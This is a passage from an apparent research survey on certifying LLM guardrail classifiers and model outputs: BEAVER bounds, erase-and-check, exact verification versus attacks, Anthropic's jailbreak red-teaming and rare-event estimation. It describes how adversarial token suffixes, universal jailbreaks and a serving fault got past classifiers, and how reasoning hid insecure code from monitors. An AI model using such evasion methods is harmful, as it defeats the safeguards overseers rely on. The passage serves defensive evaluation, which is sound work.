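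It is less suited to rare failures. The tolerance for toxicity and code was 0.001, so a harmful response with a probability of one in a million stays in the unresolved part. That part can be large. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the average lower and upper bounds were 0.684 and 0.908. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took about 50 times as many runs and shrank the average gap between them only from 0.27 to 0.18. Even a prompt certified as safe may produce a failing response up to one time in ten.

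Response length is the main obstacle. BEAVER caps responses at 16 tokens on the email task and 32 on the others, and treats a response that reaches the cap as complete. Any single long response is very improbable, so with a much higher cap, nearly all the probability would be spread across branches that are each too unlikely to explore.

Each certificate also covers one fixed prompt. To generalize to more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 as a random sample. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task's larger pool are risky for each of the five models. This bound is statistical and depends on how they built the pool.

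The main results are for sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Many deployed systems use a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens. When Qwen3-4B always picked the most likely token, the number of risky toxicity prompts fell from 52 to 31, so a developer has to verify the settings that users will get. Two runs with identical settings also put 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in different categories, because rounding differences slightly changed the server's probabilities.

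Finally, BEAVER takes the checker as given, so if the toxicity classifier misjudges a response, the certificate inherits the mistake. But a developer could also test a guardrail classifier by writing a checker that fails a response only if a trusted test rejects it and the guardrail lets it through. BEAVER would then bound how often the model's answers to a prompt get past the guardrail when they shouldn't. A similar checker could look for wrong answers that a reward model scores highly.

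Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to test whether reading a model's reasoning is enough to judge its answer, an assumption behind some text monitors. In 164 samples from a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security checker, but BEAVER certified the answer that followed as risky in 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, so the risk was not visible in the reasoning.

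### A bound from one side

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same tree for harmful responses only. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt and compute the difference between the two groups' average activations. The search then favours branches that are probable and whose activations point in the harmful direction. The total probability of the harmful branches it finds is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the direction predicts harm poorly.

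In one test, the prompt asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and the checker looked for three chemical names. At temperature 1, with ten candidate tokens per step and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful response. Sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, which showed only that the probability was below 5.2%, with 95% confidence. The true value could be anywhere from about one in 2.4 million to one in 19. The checker was crude, because it would count a refusal that named one of the chemicals as harmful.

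Whether a positive lower bound is alarming depends on its size. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, a softmax gives every possible text some probability, including every harmful one. For a similar prompt given to Microsoft's Phi-4, the bound was only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The method can never certify a prompt as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of it and ran it on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, with a budget for each prompt based on BEAVER's runs. It certified 20 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. But the test used the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed the method for much rarer events.

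### Checking every shortened prompt

The methods above search over what a model writes, but the developer of a guardrail classifier that reads prompts needs a guarantee over what an attacker might type. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtain such a guarantee by changing how the classifier is used.

The erase-and-check procedure defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt to disguise it. In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to d tokens at the end. The procedure runs a safety filter on the prompt as received, then on each version made by erasing the last 1, 2, ..., d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

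If the filter flags a harmful prompt P, the procedure always blocks P followed by any string of up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions it checks is P. For d = 20, the procedure needs only 21 checks to cover every possible addition. The proof doesn't depend on the filter's size or design.

The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For a received prompt of n tokens, it grows roughly as nd for one inserted block, (nd)ᵏ for k blocks, and nᵈ for tokens scattered anywhere. The table gives the counts for a 50-token prompt.

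| What the attacker may add | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 20,876 |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | About 18 million |

The guarantee applies only if the filter catches the original prompt. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts, so erase-and-check provably blocks at least 92% of them after any allowed addition. A smaller classifier, fine-tuned from DistilBERT, flagged all 120 of its test prompts, but these came from the same dataset as its training examples. Without erase-and-check, an automated attack cut that classifier's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

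More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 811 checks would block 56% of harmless prompts. Real errors are far from independent, and Kumar and colleagues also trained the smaller classifier on shortened versions of harmless prompts. When the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens, the classifier still passed 98% of harmless prompts, and each prompt took about 0.3 seconds. Erasing up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

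The guarantee does not cover reworded prompts, because the original prompt must appear intact inside the longer one. If an attacker replaces even a single word, the filter may or may not catch the new prompt.

### Why inputs are harder to search

A search over all prompts can't use the pruning rule, because each added token can raise or lower a classifier's score, so the score of a partial prompt doesn't limit the scores of its continuations. For example, "How do I poison" might score as harmful, while "How do I poison-proof my kitchen for a toddler" should not.

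*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that if a verifier can only run a model on inputs and observe the outputs, then in the worst case the number of runs it needs to certify a property for every string up to a given length is proportional to the number of such strings. The paper doesn't give a proof, but a short argument shows why. Suppose a verifier certifies a classifier without trying some string t. Another classifier could give the same outputs on every string the verifier tried but fail on t, and the verifier would wrongly certify that one too.

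BEAVER avoids this problem because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. An unexplored branch with a probability of 0.001 can change the answer by at most 0.001. An attacker's prompts have no such probabilities, and the attacker could use any string that the search left untested.

The limit applies only to black-box methods. A verifier that reads the weights can rule out a whole region in one calculation, although its bounds are too loose for deep transformers. Standard verification algorithms exist for weighted automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest translating the model into one. Their construction starts from a one-layer transformer and fills in a table of its outputs on pairs of strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, the table would have about 10¹⁸ entries. They have not tried the method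 on a real transformer.

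## What would exact search add to red-teaming of frontier models?

No complete verifier can handle the classifiers that guard frontier models, so nobody can count the failures in them that red-teaming has missed. But researchers have run both attacks and exact searches on the same problems in small networks, which shows how many failures the attacks missed.

### What attacks miss on small networks

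Tjeng and colleagues ran a gradient attack and their MIP verifier on the same test images of handwritten digits. The table covers four networks with the same design, each trained to withstand changes of a different size. For every image and all four networks, the verifier determined whether an allowed change could cause an error. The last column leaves out images that the network gets wrong unchanged, because finding those takes no attack.

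| Allowed change per pixel | Wrong without a change | Errors the attack found | Errors that exist | Share of breakable images the attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The attack missed counterexamples most often on images where the smallest harmful change was close to the limit. In these cases, counterexamples fill only a small part of the region, and few starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues gave the attack one random start per image when they studied these misses, and more starts would probably have found some of the missed counterexamples. They also point out that a developer could train a network to have most of its counterexamples near the limit, which would make it look robust under attack when it isn't.

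A second comparison measures how close attacks come to the smallest harmful change. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran a strong iterative attack to find a small change that produced that label. They then used Reluplex to search for a smaller change, halving the interval that contained the minimum size until it was narrower than 0.001.

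Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. In those, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 per pixel and the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Taking random steps before the attack did not help much, but a small step towards the true minimum was enough for the attack to reach it. The unfinished searches may include the cases where the attack did worst, so the average gap across all 90 could be larger.

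The same method can test a defence. In 35 cases, the search finished on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The minimum change needed to fool the network rose about 4.2-fold, from 0.039 on the ordinary network to 0.165 on the trained one, though in seven of the 35 cases it fell, by 12.8% on average. The attack alone would have shown a similar overall improvement, from 0.042 to 0.18, but only the exact search could show that no future attack would undo the improvement on those images.

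The 2025 verification competition seems to show a much larger gap. In the results from Kaulen and colleagues, the sampling tool SobolBox found 317 counterexamples on 9 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN found 1,082 on 16. On the nine benchmarks that SobolBox entered, the counts are 317 and 803. Nearly all of that difference comes from two of them:

| Benchmark | SobolBox | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 215 | 647 |
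| Logic puzzles encoded as networks | 10 | 50 |
| The other seven | 92 | 106 |

The puzzles are especially hard for a sampler, because an input counts as a solution only if every entry is 0 or 1.

However, these figures compare α,β-CROWN with a weak attack. α,β-CROWN also runs gradient attacks, and the results do not separate the counterexamples it found by attack from those it found by branching. The running times suggest that attacks found many of them. On roughly the first two dozen collision-avoidance problems with counterexamples, α,β-CROWN answered in 6.3 to 6.6 seconds, of which about 6 seconds was start-up time. One of those problems took NeuralSAT 114 seconds, and PyRAT did not solve it. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple used no branching and found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner. A good gradient attack probably finds most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks.

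Exact search has a clearer advantage when somebody has hidden the failure. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples planted in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT found 30. The α,β-CROWN team also built the benchmark, which may have helped its tool. Exact search's advantage in finding hidden failures matters mainly to a regulator checking a vendor's classifier.

None of these experiments measured attacks on text. Someone attacking a guardrail classifier has to choose real tokens and usually can't see the weights, which makes the attack harder, but they can write anything instead of staying inside a region. The miss rates for images are therefore a warning about attacks in general, but they can't be used as estimates for language models.

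### How Anthropic red-teams its guardrails

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

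No participant got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues then used eight test questions to compare newer designs. One was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt, while the older system judged the two separately. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

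| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Cost relative to the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | Four at half detail, after 27 hours on average | About 67% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | One at half detail, after 100 hours | 100% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None at close to full detail | About 19% |

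The production system uses a linear probe as its first stage and needs less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no attack that got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model.

The counts are too small to compare the systems precisely. If the first two systems in the table were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards and questions changed for the two-stage test.

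Red-teaming results also depend on who does the attacking. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and much effort. A developer who looked only at the bounty results would have been too confident in the system.

Red-teaming also finds failures that a proof about the classifier would miss. One apparent universal jailbreak reported to Sharma and colleagues was caused by a fault in the serving software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response. The classifier had made the right decision, so users could have received harmful text even if a certificate for the classifier had been true.

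### Where exact search could fit into a testing programme

#### Heads and probes

The closed-form check on a classifier's last step can certify a whole box or ball of vectors with very little computation, but nobody has a region that provably contains the vectors of the texts an attacker would write. For now, the check's most practical use is to find correct verdicts that numerical noise could overturn.

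The response classifier that Sharma and colleagues describe is convenient for such a check because it scores every token with a linear head and stops the response as soon as one score crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, each token's vector can vary within its own box, and the lowest possible scores for three tokens are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The classifier is then certain to stop the response by the second token, even though the other two could score below the threshold.

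#### A small first-stage filter

In a two-stage system, the second stage checks only the texts that the first stage flags, so the whole system misses any harmful text that the first stage misses. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computing. A developer could therefore set the first-stage threshold just below the lowest score that exact search finds over all the chosen regions, and measure how much more traffic the second stage would have to process.

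Cunningham and colleagues give enough figures to estimate the added cost. Their first stage accounted for about 77% of the system's cost and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which accounted for the rest. Doubling the share sent on to 20% would therefore add roughly 23% to the total, and a developer could decide whether a certificate was worth that much. Without a second stage, the same threshold would mean refusing 20% of traffic, which no company would accept.

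Exact search would be practical for a filter the size of the safeNLP networks. With a limit of 20 seconds each, all 1,080 safeNLP problems take at most six hours. But the first stage in Anthropic's two-stage system was a language model about a third the size of the second, which is far too large for any complete verifier. A complete verifier could handle a tiny filter on top of a language model's vectors, but the certificate would not cover the language model.

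#### A finite set of templates

Testers can check every text generated from a set of attack templates, just as they can with short lists of word substitutions. For example, combining 500 harmful requests, 1,000 ways of presenting them and 20 languages would produce 10 million texts. A classifier processing 1,000 texts a second could check them all in under three hours. Running them through the production system would take longer, but could also reveal software faults like the one in Anthropic's early test.

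Anthropic already has much of the material for such a set. Sharma and colleagues generate training data by translating, paraphrasing and otherwise transforming requests, including in combination. Exhaustive testing takes much longer when transformations are combined. Allowing any two of the 1,000 presentations in sequence would raise the count to 10 billion texts and the time to about 116 days. The result also doesn't cover presentations missing from the list, and a classifier trained on the same templates would do better on them than on new ones.

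#### Testing the attackers

Exact search can also measure how good a red-teaming method is. A developer would train a small classifier, use a complete verifier to find which regions contain counterexamples, and then count how many of those regions the method finds a counterexample in. The safeNLP comparison above measures SobolBox this way. For text, if the set of prompts is small enough, the developer can find every failure by brute force and test human red-teamers as well.

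This would make it more informative when an attack finds nothing. An attack that finds 95% of the known failures on small models deserves more trust than one that finds a third. But nobody has shown that these rates carry over to large models. Carlini and colleagues make a more limited argument for working at small scale. They expect a defence that fails on a large problem to fail on a small one too, so an exact test on a small network can expose it. A defence that passes the small test could still fail on the large problem.

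#### Counterexamples for retraining

Developers could retrain a classifier on counterexamples until the verifier returns UNSAT, as control engineers do with Lyapunov functions. It is unclear whether exact counterexamples make better training data than those from attacks. Carlini and colleagues found that the true minimum distortion was about 12% below the attack's result both before and after adversarial training. Training on counterexamples from attacks had therefore produced real robustness, not just resistance to the attack used in training. A sensible procedure would use attacks for most of the training and save exact search for the final check.

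With a guardrail classifier, the developer would also have to choose which part to retrain. If only the head changes, a box of vectors remains valid and the developer can add counterexample vectors directly. If the backbone changes, the same texts get new vectors, and the developer must rebuild the boxes before each search. Converting counterexamples to text would avoid that problem, but no reliable method exists.

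### Estimating failures too rare to sample

For some purposes, a developer needs to know how often a failure occurs rather than whether it can occur. In ordinary testing, if n random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion tests without a failure, or about 35 days at 1,000 texts a second.

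*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to do this with fewer tests, a problem it calls low-probability estimation. The developer specifies a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, then estimates the probability that the property holds. If that probability is much smaller than 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain none that produce the property, so the developer can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton study a simple version in which the model always picks the most likely next token and the property is that it picks one particular token.

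Some of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that are likely to cause the event and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Suppose a failure occurs only when three positions in a prompt contain three specific tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁹. If we instead sample each of those tokens with a probability of one half, the failure will occur in one draw out of eight. Each such draw is (0.5/0.001)³, or 125 million, times as likely as under the original probabilities, so we count it as 8 × 10⁻⁹ of a failure. The average over all draws is one eighth of that, which is the correct rate of 10⁻⁹.

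Importance sampling gives an estimate, not an upper bound, because the sampler may rarely draw the tokens that cause the most failures. If a set of tokens it almost never draws causes failures a hundred times as often as the ones it usually draws, the estimate will be about a hundred times too low, and the error won't be detectable from the sample.

A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), targets probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Its method, GA-AMLS, works on the model's final activation vector instead of the text. The event occurs when that vector gives the target token a higher score than every other token. Vectors vary continuously, so a search can approach the event gradually, whereas changing one token of the text can change the score abruptly. But any such method has to represent how often different vectors occur, and rare events depend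 on the extremes of that distribution, where there is least data.

For a guardrail classifier, the corresponding event would be a harmful text scoring below the threshold, which is again a simple condition on the vector if the head is linear. The Gaussian coverage figures from Kezins and colleagues are estimates of this type, and they disagree with ordinary test results, which shows how misleading a fitted distribution can be.

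Rare-event estimation suits reward models better than guardrail classifiers, because the model being trained supplies a real distribution of answers. If the reward model badly overrates one in a billion of those answers, a training run that scores 100 million has about a 10% chance of encountering one. The developer would have to update the estimate as training changes the model. For a guardrail classifier, the probability is irrelevant if an attacker writes the one prompt in a billion that fools it. BEAVER's bounds are firmer than these estimates, but each covers only a single prompt and short responses.

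### The dispute over formal guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues made a prominent case for formal guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework combines a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started the Safeguarded AI research programme to develop the approach.

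The strongest evidence for their view is that defences have often survived every known attack and then failed. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers quickly broke over half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The expert attacks on Anthropic's two-stage system fit the same pattern. A correct certificate would rule out such failures within the region it covers, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

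Developers who rely on red-teaming can reply that they never expected a perfect classifier. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and Sharma and colleagues describe their classifiers as layers that each catch some of what the others miss. On this view, the aim is to make attacks take more time and effort, so the rise from 27 to 100 hours for a universal jailbreak is useful progress, even though it doesn't prove that the next attacker will need as long. A SAT verdict doesn't measure that effort, because it is the same whether the failure takes minutes or years to find.

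Andrew Dickson raised a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about a mathematical model, and he argues that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about what an AI system will do in it. This is a serious problem for a proof that a system will never contribute to a biological attack, but less of a problem for a proof that a classifier's score stays above 0.5. The classifier proof needs no model of the world, because the network's weights and arithmetic are fully known apart from rounding.

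Choosing the region then becomes the hard part. A certificate might cover a box around 10,000 known harmful prompts, but an attacker could write a prompt outside it. If managers or regulators read "verified" as "safe", they might cut the red-teaming budget and leave the system worse protected than before. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no certificate for kinds of harm missing from the prompts used to build the regions.

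Advocates of verification can answer that red-teaming has the same gap, and that the gap is harder to see there. Outsiders can criticise the exact region a certificate covers, but they can't tell from a report of 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak which strategies went untried. That is a good reason to publish the region with the verdict, but it doesn't make the region more relevant. Human red-teamers can also change strategy when they notice an opening, while a solver is confined to its region. At present, certificates for a classifier's head would be a poor replacement for red-teaming hours.

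AI already helps to build verifiers such as Vibecheck. AI systems that write proofs could also suggest the intermediate sets that a compositional proof needs, such as the condition |a| + |b| ≤ 2 in the two-neuron example. An ordinary verifier would then check each part, so a bad suggestion would waste time but could not produce a false certificate. The hardness theorems do not rule out this approach, because they concern only the worst possible networks.

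However, a better prover can't prove a false property. Most of the safeNLP boxes contain counterexamples, as do all the single boxes Kezins and colleagues built. For regions like these, the developer first has to retrain the classifier or define a better region. AI could help here too, by proposing properties nobody had thought to check or rewordings that the region should include. People would still have to judge whether those proposals describe the harm they want to prevent.
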